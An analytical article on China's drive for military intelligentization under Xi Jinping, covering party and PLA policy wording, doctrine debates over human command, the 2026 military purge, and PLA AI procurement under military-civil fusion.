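# Military intelligentization in China under Xi Jinping

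## What is military intelligentization, and what has Xi Jinping said about it?

Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is the Chinese Communist Party's term for building artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines into how its armed forces gather information, command and fight. Xi Jinping, China's leader, made it a task for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in October 2017. Party and state bodies have since written it into their main planning documents, and Xi raised it again in July 2026. Chinese military writers also use the term intelligentized warfare for war in which AI shapes sensing, command, weapons and influence over people's minds. Most of the detailed theories of such a war come from these writers rather than from Xi.

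The PLA answers to the Communist Party rather than to the Chinese state, through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands all the services. Xi has chaired the CMC since 2012. Beijing Review's *Xi Jinping on Military Development* (2020) gives his three titles: president of the country, general secretary of the party's Central Committee and chairman of the CMC. The presidency is the state post and the one foreigners hear most about, but Xi's power over the army comes from the other two. Under the party's CMC chairman responsibility system, the chairman has ultimate responsibility for military affairs. Officers, planners and weapons factories can therefore start work on the basis of a single clause from Xi, and analysts abroad study such clauses word by word.

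### Three layers, built at once

The PLA sorts its modernization into three layers. Mechanization (机械化) means engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) means sensors, networks and data that let units share one picture of the battlefield. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI and autonomy.

The layers depend on each other. For example, a group of drones that choose their own route to a target need airframes that can fly far enough, data links, and current information about where things are. Without these, even good steering software is of little use.

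*China's National Defense in the New Era*, the defence white paper published by the State Council Information Office in 2019, acknowledged that the PLA had not completed mechanization and urgently needed better informatization. It also warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap, and said the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". An army in that position can't skip a layer, but if it completes them strictly in turn, its rivals will be using AI while it is still working on the earlier ones. The party's solution is "integrated development" (融合发展) of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

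### What Xi said, and what others wrote

The party holds a congress every five years, at which the general secretary delivers a report on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee. *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), published by the state news agency Xinhua, sets the Chinese text of Xi's report to the 19th Congress in October 2017 beside the official English. The phrase on AI is 加快军事智能化发展, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". It is the sixth of eight items in one sentence, between the use of military force and better joint operations. The official English, "speed up development of intelligent military", is ungrammatical and easy to dismiss as a loose remark about a smarter army. The same translation also obscures informatization, rendering it as "IT application". A reader relying on the English would hardly have noticed that Xi was naming a whole layer of modernization.

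Xi also addresses the PLA's delegates at the yearly session of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. On 12 March 2019, he told them to carry out the military's five-year plan on schedule. Beijing Review's excerpts from that speech, and from others going back to 2012, contain nothing about AI. The excerpts are short and edited, so they are weak evidence of whether he discussed it.

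The July 2019 white paper explicitly named AI, along with quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. It said that war was moving towards its informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", though this was the government's wording and not a quotation from Xi. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, read the sentence as a sign that Beijing saw a new form of war coming. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* traces part of the white paper's language to its 2015 predecessor, which had already described weapons as becoming intelligent and unmanned. The 2019 paper extended that description to war itself.

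In October 2020 the Central Committee adopted proposals for the next five-year plan at a plenary session. The key phrase, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". The committee also wanted faster development of intelligentized weapons, and it set a new goal for 2027. The official English wording had meanwhile changed again. Xinhua's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) refers to a "mechanized, informationized and smart military".

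Xi's fullest public statement on the subject was his *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022), delivered on 16 October 2022. Xi said the party would continue the integrated development of the three layers (the third is now "the application of smart technologies" in the official English), study the characteristics of informatized and intelligent warfare and the laws that govern it, and "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". It is a little surprising that Xi was still telling the army to work out the rules of intelligent warfare three years after the government had put it on the horizon. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reasonably concludes that the PLA had not yet settled on a doctrine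 for such a war.

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030, gives more detail on the systems involved. The NPC adopted it on 12 March 2026, and its military wording closely follows a Central Committee proposal of October 2025, which CSET has also translated. Two chapters deal with defence. The legislators called for faster work on unmanned intelligent forces and on ways to counter an enemy's, and for upgrades to traditional forces. The plan's next sentence moves from network information systems to data resources to an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系), an order that reflects how each layer depends on the one before it.

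Analysts disagree on how big a change this is. Writing for the defence-intelligence company Janes, Nishanth P (2026) says in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* that the plan prioritizes the move to intelligentized warfare. A few lines of the plan support that reading, but the same chapters also cover nuclear and other strategic deterrence, logistics, training, budgets, procurement, corruption and border defence, and they don't rank AI above the rest. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang (2026) compares the plan with its two predecessors under Xi and finds that unmanned and intelligent warfare, data resources and the intelligentized military system all appear for the first time. Much of the rest repeats earlier plans. For example, a new programme to modernize military theory follows an older call to do the same. Tang takes the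 repetition as a sign that past policies fell short of what the leadership wanted, which would mean that the tasks Xi set in 2022 are still unfinished.

Xi's latest statement came on 30 July 2026, two days before the PLA's anniversary, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. At these regular sessions, an expert lectures, the members discuss and the general secretary speaks. The lecturer was Sun Zheng, from the CMC's strategic planning office. According to Xinhua's official Chinese summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi told the meeting to strengthen the military use of unmanned intelligent technology, to deepen the building and use of network information systems, and to "gradually build an intelligentized military system" (逐步构建智能化军事体系). These instructions take up one sentence of the summary, after Xi's longer remarks on party control of the army and on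 corruption.

English readers again missed the line on AI because Xinhua's short English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), omits it. The report also omits the anti-corruption passage and nearly everything else of substance, so there is no good reason to suspect anyone of hiding the AI part in particular.

### From "speed up" to "gradually"

The table sets out the wording in order, with the people or body behind each text.

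| Date | Text | Whose words | Pace and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 19th Congress report | Xi, for the Central Committee | Speed up military intelligentization |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | Government | Speed up development of an "intelligent military" |
| October 2020 | Plenum proposals | Central Committee | Accelerate integrated development of the three layers |
| October 2022 | 20th Congress report | Xi, for the Central Committee | Continue integrated development; speed up unmanned, intelligent capabilities |
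| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | NPC, after a party proposal | Accelerate integrated development and unmanned intelligent forces; build an intelligentized military system |
| July 2026 | Politburo study session | Xi, in Xinhua's summary | Strengthen use of unmanned intelligent technology; gradually build the system |

The adverb "gradually" in the bottom row is too little evidence to conclude that Xi has become more patient since 2017. In 2017 Xi wanted a process to go faster, while in July 2026 he was talking about a complete system for a whole army, which can only be built in stages. Only four months earlier, the NPC had attached "accelerate" (加快) both to the three layers and to unmanned forces, and had called for building the system without saying "gradually". Xi may have slowed the programme down between March and July, but nothing else in the July summary suggests that, and he also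 asked for more military use of the technology.

The Strategist's commentary noted in 2022 that the wording had become more moderate since 2017, because Xi now spoke of continuing the integrated development of all three layers. It offered two plausible explanations: some in the PLA might want to consolidate the older layers first, or the change might reflect a dispute over funding. But Xi's 2022 report still used "speed up", now for unmanned forces, and by October 2025 the Central Committee was again calling for faster integrated development. This undercuts any reading of the 2022 wording as a sign that the party was easing off.

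We can probably learn more from new nouns than from changes in verbs. When "intelligentized military system" first appears in a five-year plan, officials have to act on it. The plan's closing chapters direct central government money first to the plan's major tasks and projects, and require ministries and provinces to draw up work programmes. But this doesn't show how much money goes to AI or what it buys. Tang points out that China never completes every objective of a five-year plan within the five years, but adds that new regulations and the recent purges of senior officers may make it harder to pretend to comply.

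Xi's public instructions on military intelligentization in the two congress reports and the July session come to five short passages. The congress reports are collective documents that Xi delivered for the Central Committee, and the July remarks survive only as a news agency's paraphrase. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the military section of either report, in the plan's two defence chapters or in the July summary, which use "intelligent", "unmanned" and "intelligentized" instead. The government named AI in the white paper, and most of the remaining detail comes from PLA authors and foreign analysts. Confident claims about what Xi believes AI will do are therefore usually based on someone else's article. Xi may well have said much more in private, for instance to the CMC.

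### 2027, 2035 and mid-century

In 2017 Xi called on the PLA to basically achieve mechanization and make great progress on informatization by 2020, basically complete its modernization by 2035, and become a world-class force by the middle of the century. The 2020 plenum added a goal for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding, and the party now speaks of a "new three-step" strategy with goals for 2027, 2035 and mid-century.

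The 2027 target is the nearest and the vaguest. Officially, it is to achieve "the goals for the centenary". CSET's translators had to add the word "modernized" in brackets to the 2020 text to say what sort of military the party wanted by then. The Strategist's commentary says it is reasonable to interpret the target as meaning that Xi wants the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by force by 2027, and notes that this matches the reported view of US intelligence agencies. That may be correct, but Xi did not say it in the congress report.

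The 2035 goal is to modernize military theory, organization, personnel and weapons in step with the country as a whole. The mid-century goal is a "world-class" force, a standard that depends on what other armies are like by then. None of the three dates has a technical target for AI, such as a number of autonomous vehicles, a share of units with AI tools or a standard of reliability. Outsiders therefore have difficulty telling whether the PLA is ahead of schedule or behind it.

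At the July session, Xi also called for "decisive progress" towards the 2035 goal by 2030, when the current plan ends. He told the Politburo that the test of modernization is always combat power, and asked for realistic trials and evaluation to check it. The public summary does not include a way to measure combat power.

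## How does the PLA expect to fight an intelligentized war?

PLA writers expect the side that understands the battlefield sooner and can act on that understanding to win an intelligentized war. In their account, software sorts large amounts of sensor data, identifies the links that hold an enemy's forces together and proposes ways to break them. Unmanned swarms do much of the attacking, other operations target the enemy's morale, and a human commander makes the final decisions. The PLA keeps its combat regulations secret, so outsiders infer its expectations from textbooks and the military press.

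In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, a short commentary, Mayer (2025) probably goes too far in reading the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, as making intelligentized warfare the PLA's dominant model of future conflict. In late November 2026 PLA Daily, the CMC's newspaper, reported that the PLA was issuing a new official dictionary of military terms to replace the 2011 edition. The dictionary has a new entry for "unmanned swarm saturation attack" (无人集群饱和攻击), but an expert who helped compile it still described the coming war as joint operations "under informatized conditions", a phrase from the PLA's older doctrine.

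### Breaking a system instead of an army

System destruction warfare is based on the idea that a modern force is a system of connected sensors, networks, command posts, weapons and supplies. A destroyer with full magazines may contribute little if it can't receive target data. The attacker therefore first targets the parts whose loss would disable the most others, such as a data relay or an airborne radar.

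One way the PLA expects to fight an intelligentized war is through multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA first stated the concept in 2021, according to SpaceNews's summary of a Pentagon report. In a statement printed by SOFREP, the US Army's training command, TRADOC, said the PLA would use big data and AI to find "key vulnerabilities in the U.S. operational system", then combine forces from several domains to strike them. For example, one unit might jam a relay satellite while another fires missiles at the ground station that could replace it. Human planners can map such a network, but AI would help most once the attack begins, when the network's operators will reroute traffic and the map will need redrawing in minutes.

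Much of the English-language detail on this concept comes from American officers, who may have made it seem tidier than it is. The phrase does not appear in PLA Daily's long articles from August and November 2026 on military AI agents, combat systems and battlefield cognition.

The PLA needs its own network to do any of this. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) connects the PLA's decision to create information support, cyberspace and aerospace forces to the same systems thinking. Defense One (2025) reported that the Information Support Force is building a network to fuse data from operational units into "dynamic kill networks", in which a sensor in one service can send target data to a weapon in another.

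An army that connects all its systems also gives its enemy more targets. Writing in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng warn that one failed node could spread errors through automated decisions until the whole system collapses. They want a mesh of distributed units instead of a chain.

### Speed, swarms and morale

Military writers often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In May 2021 PLA Daily listed how long the loop had taken in past wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost no time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The figures are suspiciously neat, and they can't show that command as a whole became hundreds of times faster, because a drone crew that strikes a tank it has just filmed is doing a much smaller job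 than a headquarters planning an air campaign.

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng make a better case for speed in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026. They argue that the best plan keeps changing in a fast-changing battle, so a commander who waits for it will act late. They want software to list the possible plans quickly and estimate each one's chance of success and drawbacks, so the commander can choose one that is good enough.

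A drone swarm can get past a ship's defenses by outnumbering its interceptors. A ship that carries 40 interceptors and fires two at each incoming drone can engage only 20 drones, so a twenty-first would get through even if every interceptor worked. If the drones share information, the survivors can also go after targets that the first ones missed. A September 2025 article by Chai Shan in the PLA Daily took this idea furthest, predicting that uncrewed systems would lead future air formations. Chai wrote that "the future form of air warfare is ultimately and inevitably intelligentized aerial combat" (translation quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). The Washington Times called the article an internal report, but the PLA Daily is a public newspaper.

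Two years before Chai's forecast, PLA Daily (2023) had conceded that unmanned platforms had little intelligence or autonomy and that their technical standards made them hard to group with crewed ones. Chai used "inevitably" to predict where the technology would lead, not to describe what squadrons could do in 2025.

PLA writers also want to influence what enemy soldiers, leaders and civilians perceive and whether they keep fighting, which they call cognitive warfare. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal China Military Science that it would be the basis of advanced combat capability, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Mayer suggests that language models could produce tailored propaganda to weaken Taiwan's will to resist. This is the least developed part of the concept. Planners can count missed interceptions, but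 they would have trouble showing that a fake video, rather than missile strikes, had lowered morale.

"New quality combat forces" is the PLA's name for units and capabilities in newer fields, including unmanned systems, space and cyberspace. The label is broad enough to cover almost any ambitious programme. The PLA uses the category to decide what to build, and planners connect it to system destruction warfare, a theory of how to win, when they ask which new units could find or disable an enemy's weak points. Liu Zhen of the South China Morning Post reported that PLA researchers, writing in a party newspaper about Xi's idea of "new quality combat power", listed AI-driven naval warfare and aerospace combat among the priorities.

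### An illustration: finding and striking a ship

The following example uses invented numbers and does not describe a known PLA system. It expands on the sequence that PLA Daily gave for precision strikes in March 2021: detection and identification, tracking, strike, and assessment. In the example, a PLA commander is looking for one enemy destroyer in a busy stretch of sea.

| Step | What AI does | What can go wrong | What a human decides |
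|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Scans satellite, drone and radar data for ships and directs other sensors to likely ones | Cloud hides the ship, or a decoy imitates it | Where to search, and which areas to neglect |
| Data fusion | Combines reports into one track for each ship | It merges two ships, or discards an odd report that was right | How much disagreement between sensors to accept |
| Target identification | Estimates the chance that a track is the destroyer | The enemy has corrupted the training data, or a merchant ship looks similar | Whether the evidence is good enough |
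| Proposed options | Compares weapons, routes and timing | It learned from exercises that don't resemble this enemy | The aim, the limits and the acceptable risk |
| Commander's decision | Ranks the options and shows its confidence | The commander approves in a hurry without checking | Whether to strike at all |
| Strike | Coordinates the missiles and updates the ship's position | Jamming cuts the data link, or a missile homes in on another ship | Whether to call off the attack, if the link still works |
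| Damage assessment | Compares images from before and after | Smoke makes a damaged ship look destroyed | Whether to fire again |

The faster a sighting is processed, the less sea has to be searched. At 30 knots, the destroyer covers about 9 kilometres in ten minutes and 56 in an hour. If the last sighting is ten minutes old, the ship is somewhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle covers about 9,700 square kilometres, 36 times as much. SpaceNews reported that by 2024 China had over 1,000 satellites, more than 360 of them for intelligence and surveillance. These help find a moving ship only if people or software process their data before the ship has moved too far.

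Even accurate software can struggle to identify a target among many ships. Suppose one of 200 ships in an area is a destroyer, and the software recognizes it 95% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about ten merchant ships, so the chance that any one flagged ship is the destroyer is only about 9%. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the ship, the chance rises to about 64%. That assumes the two sensors make mistakes independently, but a good decoy is designed to fool both.

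Sheng Fei and colleagues sensibly propose that the system automatically hand a case to a person when its confidence is low. They also want humans to be able to trace how the software reached its proposals. However, the handoff doesn't help when the software is wrong but its confidence is high.

The commander also sees only what the software has kept. Zhang and Meng want algorithms to strip out "noise" and deliver a cleaned, ranked product instead of raw data. That would save a lot of time, but if the algorithm has filtered out the one report of a merchant ship in the same spot, the commander could still refuse the strike but wouldn't know there was a reason to.

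### The debate on human command

PLA Daily's survey of military intelligentization on 24 October 2026 opens with a quotation from Friedrich Engels, who argued that once armies use a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against the commander's will. PLA authors disagree about how far AI should change the way the PLA fights.

They commonly distinguish three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts without approval or supervision. Sheng Fei and colleagues expect armies to move from the first to the second and perhaps eventually to the third. They propose that officers set rules and limits in advance, and that many small "micro decision centres" act within them. In the ship example, an officer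 could approve a rule that lets drones attack any destroyer inside a given area for the next hour, but would never see the individual target.

Sheng and colleagues also insist on final human control, but once the human is out of the loop, that seems to mean only having written the rules well. Mayer writes that in the 2020 textbook, AI is used to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them, but cites a Western scholar rather than the textbook itself. If Mayer is right, Sheng and colleagues have moved some way from the textbook's position.

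Others are more cautious. Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao, writing in PLA Daily on 19 August 2026, want a human kept in the loop. They warn that nobody may be clearly responsible when a machine decides to kill, and that officers who rely on AI will lose their skill at command, so the army's ability could drop sharply if the system failed. PLA Daily had already warned in May 2020 that human supervision of both strategic and tactical decisions might weaken greatly or disappear. By contrast, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida 2022) found PLA writers assuming that AI would itself take command and make decisions in partnership with human officers.

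In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim tried to measure the official line by searching the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly left the last word, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine, and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the yearly number of articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513.

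Lim sees this as a reassurance that PLA Daily repeats more and more often. The number of articles containing it grew 3.4-fold, but AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, so its share of AI articles rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim also says that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the reassurance barely became more common relative to them. Still, PLA Daily did not drop it as the newspaper's enthusiasm for AI grew.

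Keyword counts have other limits. A search for "human-in-the-loop" could pick up an article about American policy, and it counts a formulaic closing sentence the same as a central argument. Lim says an official newspaper can't show what officers privately believe, and treats the counts as evidence of what the institution is committed to saying. The counts also can't show how the PLA designs its software or how much time a commander would have to overrule it.

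### The purge, and whether Xi hopes machines will compensate

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, for serious violations of discipline and law. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the CMC in 2022 were now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Wu (2026) reported in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* that the party raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo on 29 October 2026, and still described him as the only CMC member besides Xi.

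Lim argues that Xi is both purging commanders and turning to AI because he doesn't fully trust the army's competence, and that he hopes machines will make up for what the commanders lacked. PLA Daily still insists that experienced commanders are irreplaceable, although the purge is leaving the PLA short of them.

Some PLA writing fits this better than Lim's counts do. Zhang and Meng claim that AI can turn command from an art that relies on the insight of a few gifted generals into a shared resource, and that the more experienced side will no longer have the advantage. That would reassure a leader who had just removed his most experienced generals. Procurement records also suggest that the PLA wants decision software to compensate for weak officers. But neither is evidence of what Xi was thinking, and PLA Daily called decisions based on experience alone slow and dull in May 2021, well before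 the January investigations.

Corruption and loyalty explain the purge without AI. The official charge, violations of discipline and law, can cover both. The removals also went far beyond experienced commanders. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) noted that the Pentagon had recorded widespread removals of generals and admirals even before January. Of the five who left the CMC, Li Shangfu came from weapons procurement and Miao Hua ran political work. They would be odd people to remove if Xi's main worry had been poor generalship. However, Wu reports that analysts think the wider anti-corruption drive now also targets underperforming officials, which leaves some room for Lim's reading.

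The PLA could be interested in AI even without a purge. American generals have plenty of recent experience, yet the United States still used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran, as InternetUA notes. Any army that expects to fight the Americans has a reason to want similar tools.

The PLA's lack of combat experience long predates this purge. The PLA last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, with border clashes into the 1980s. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from a Chinese expression for what long peace does to an army. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli's combat experience was roughly forty years old and involved no drones. Their removal probably hurt the PLA's ability to plan and run a large joint force more than its knowledge of modern combat.

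AI is a poor substitute for that kind of skill. In PLA Daily on 25 November 2026, Zhang Xicheng complained that some units with new equipment still plan and command by old habits, and that advanced machines without shared data or trained people are just "technological ornaments" (科技摆件). Software also needs data from realistic fighting, which an army at peace has to get from exercises or other countries' wars. The PLA's lack of combat experience might make AI attractive to Xi, but it also makes it harder for the PLA to build AI that works.

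The strongest evidence for Lim's argument is the vacancies on the CMC, which Lim says Xi appears willing to tolerate. The October plenum promoted the commission's one remaining general but, according to Wu, appointed no one to join him. Xi may be waiting for the 2027 party congress, when a new commission would normally take office. If he fills it with experienced commanders, Lim's argument will look much weaker.

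## What does Xi's military-civil fusion commission do, and what AI is the PLA buying?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military technology, industry and talent. Xi heads the party commission that oversees the policy and sets its plans and rules, while PLA units and institutes do the buying. Their public notices from 2023 and 2024 show that the PLA wants AI for nearly everything. Most of the projects are small and quick, such as software that recognizes ships, translates documents, merges sensor data or suggests options to a commander. State-owned defence firms still win the largest contracts, but more than 200 newer or less traditional vendors have become repeat suppliers.

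### What the commission can decide

The Politburo created the fusion commission on 22 January 2017 and put Xi in charge. Its official English name is the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, though the Chinese name (中央军民融合发展委员会) uses the word for "fusion". According to China Daily's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development*, the commission is responsible for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major issues of military-civilian integration, and it reports to the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee. Xi leads both, so this reporting line is little check on him.

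China's ministries and provinces answer to the State Council, the government's cabinet, but the PLA doesn't. Neither side can order the other to, for example, open military tenders to private firms or build ports to military standards. The commission brings both chains of command together. It has 26 senior members from the Standing Committee, the State Council and the CMC, according to *Role of Military Civil Fusion* (2025). Zhang Gaoli, a vice premier, ran its daily affairs at first, a job that usually goes to someone of lower rank, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* (2018).

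The commission's powers are clearest from its second plenary session, on 22 September 2017, when members adopted a plan for defence science and industry up to 2020, guidelines on fusion in that industry and in military logistics, and a draft regulation on economic projects closely related to defence. People's Daily Online's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017) adds that the members wanted major infrastructure to meet defence requirements and told the military to give up its closed logistics system. At the third meeting, on 2 March 2018, Xi stressed the need to reduce barriers between the commercial economy and the defence industry.

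Other bodies have to turn such decisions into contracts. In spring 2017, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the CMC's equipment department opened more than 2,000 projects to private bidders, and its patent office announced that it would declassify over 3,000 defence patents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan made military-civil fusion one of six main tasks, and a major general joined the plan's advisory committee.

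Much less is public about what the commission does now. It still has an office in Beijing, but reports of its meetings after 2018 are hard to find, and the commission doesn't appear in Xinhua's summary of Xi's July 2026 remarks on military-civilian cooperation. The members may meet without publicity, or they may have left most of the work to ministries and the PLA.

### Why officials stopped saying "fusion"

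In 2020 Premier Li Keqiang left military-civil fusion out of the government's annual work report. According to Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*, the phrase had appeared there every year since 2014. Li most likely dropped it because it had become a liability. American officials were citing it as a threat, and the Chinese government lost nothing by leaving it out. But no official has confirmed this, and McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) say in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that the reasons are unclear, though they find that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

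Officials kept the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力), which predates American alarm about military-civil fusion and so was hardly invented to disguise it. *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power* (Cheung, 2023) traces the phrase to a 2017 meeting of the fusion commission, and Xi used it alongside "military-civil fusion" in that year's congress report. War on the Rocks, an online security journal, explains it as a system that mobilizes all state and social resources to increase national power. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) described building such a system as the objective of fusion, so officials could stop saying "military-civil fusion" and still name its goal.

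Cheung found that the longer phrase received little attention at first but was mentioned 127 times between January and September 2023, after Xi had used it at the 2022 congress and again before the legislature. Xinhua reported that in July 2026 Xi called strengthening this system the "necessary path" (必由之路) to high-quality military modernization and told ministries and local governments to support the armed forces. The word "fusion" is still used in places. China Information News (2026) reported that on 7 March 2026 Xi called for stronger "military-civilian fusion supervision" (军地融合监督) in a passage on major projects.

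A government can keep a slogan going for years after the policy has stalled, so the contracts are better evidence that this one continued.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

CSET's earlier study of the PLA's AI buying covered 343 contracts from 2020. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, also at CSET, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract and usually the price. The difference between the two totals is a poor measure of growth, because the newer study covers two years and uses a different search method. Their comparison of the same months in each year is safer. It shows a rise from 1,039 notices in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in May to December 2024, or about 20% (they give 16%).

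The study found 3,789 organizations that bid and 1,560 that won at least one contract. It examined the 338 that won two or more and sorted them by their reported ownership. It uses "nontraditional vendor" to mean a company that doesn't describe itself as state-owned.

| Type of repeat winner | Number | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
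| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

*The two counts for state-owned enterprises follow from the study's other figures.*

The nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but only about a quarter of the known contract value, while about 40 state-owned firms took 63%. The most successful state-owned firm was China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems and won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. Its contracts included orders for a translation system and a decision-support system.

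"Nontraditional" suppliers can still have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, in one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Its founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company. The sale is a nearly ideal example of military-civil fusion, but it doesn't show that firms without such ties can enter the defense market.

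East China Normal University won five AI-related contracts, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which assesses Chinese universities' defence ties, had rated it low risk. One of the contracts was for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings.

The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year, so on these figures public AI contracts come to roughly 0.1% of it.

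### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. In these requests, PLA units describe what they want and invite bids. Most had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and trials. None was for a major weapon.

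Many units wanted AI decision support systems, which prepare options for a commander. Some would scan news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension abroad. Others were for combat, including one that would control more than 80 airborne platforms at once over more than 200 miles.

Several PLA units wanted to merge data from different sensors to track ships. Many requests were for help finding things underwater, including software to pick out submarines in sonar data and maps of temperature, salinity and background noise, which all affect how sound travels in the sea. Probasco and colleagues connect this to the PLA's worry about American submarines, which are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones. The same maps would also help fishing fleets and oceanographers.

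The PLA's requests for deepfakes, or realistic fake video and audio, are unusually explicit. One unit wanted a searchable library of material in at least ten languages, with tools for swapping faces in videos. Another wanted a portable system for use in Tibet. The PLA also asked for software to detect other people's deepfakes.

Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, because many requests fit several categories and others are too vague. When they write "many", they are therefore giving a judgement based on their reading, not a count. They also withhold references to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. Their definition of AI-related is broad and includes data collection and hardware that "may" run AI.

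### From a notice to a working system

Procurement requests and awards show what PLA units wanted and which suppliers they chose, but not whether the products worked or whether anyone uses them. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the proposals led to solutions that the PLA adopted.

The notices are also a skewed sample. They omit classified purchases, and the PLA probably publishes requests partly to reach companies it doesn't already know. Small experimental projects and new vendors would therefore be common in the sample even if most of the money went to established firms through closed channels. McFaul and colleagues report near-equal success rates for nontraditional vendors (61%) and state firms (63%), but these figures are also selective. They cover only organizations that had already won twice, which excludes the more than 2,200 bidders that never won anything, and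 each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". That August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. A US congressional report from November 2026 cites similar notices, including one from October 2024 for a model by the developer Zhipu on a military office network. The congressional investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

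The notices don't show that DeepSeek helped the PLA, either. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so any army can download a model and run it on its own servers. In Zhipu's case, the investigators reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they didn't say what the visitors discussed.

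Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These documents are good evidence of what researchers tried, but patented technology is even further from battlefield use than technology the PLA has contracted to buy.

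### Pipeline or market?

American politicians often describe fusion as a pipeline that the party controls. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies must share technology with the military under penalty of law. In the November 2026 report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) with the House Select Committee on China, the Republican chairmen write that Chinese AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Xi heads the party, the CMC and the fusion commission, which makes this view plausible, and a company like Zhipu would find it hard to refuse a visit from a cyber unit.

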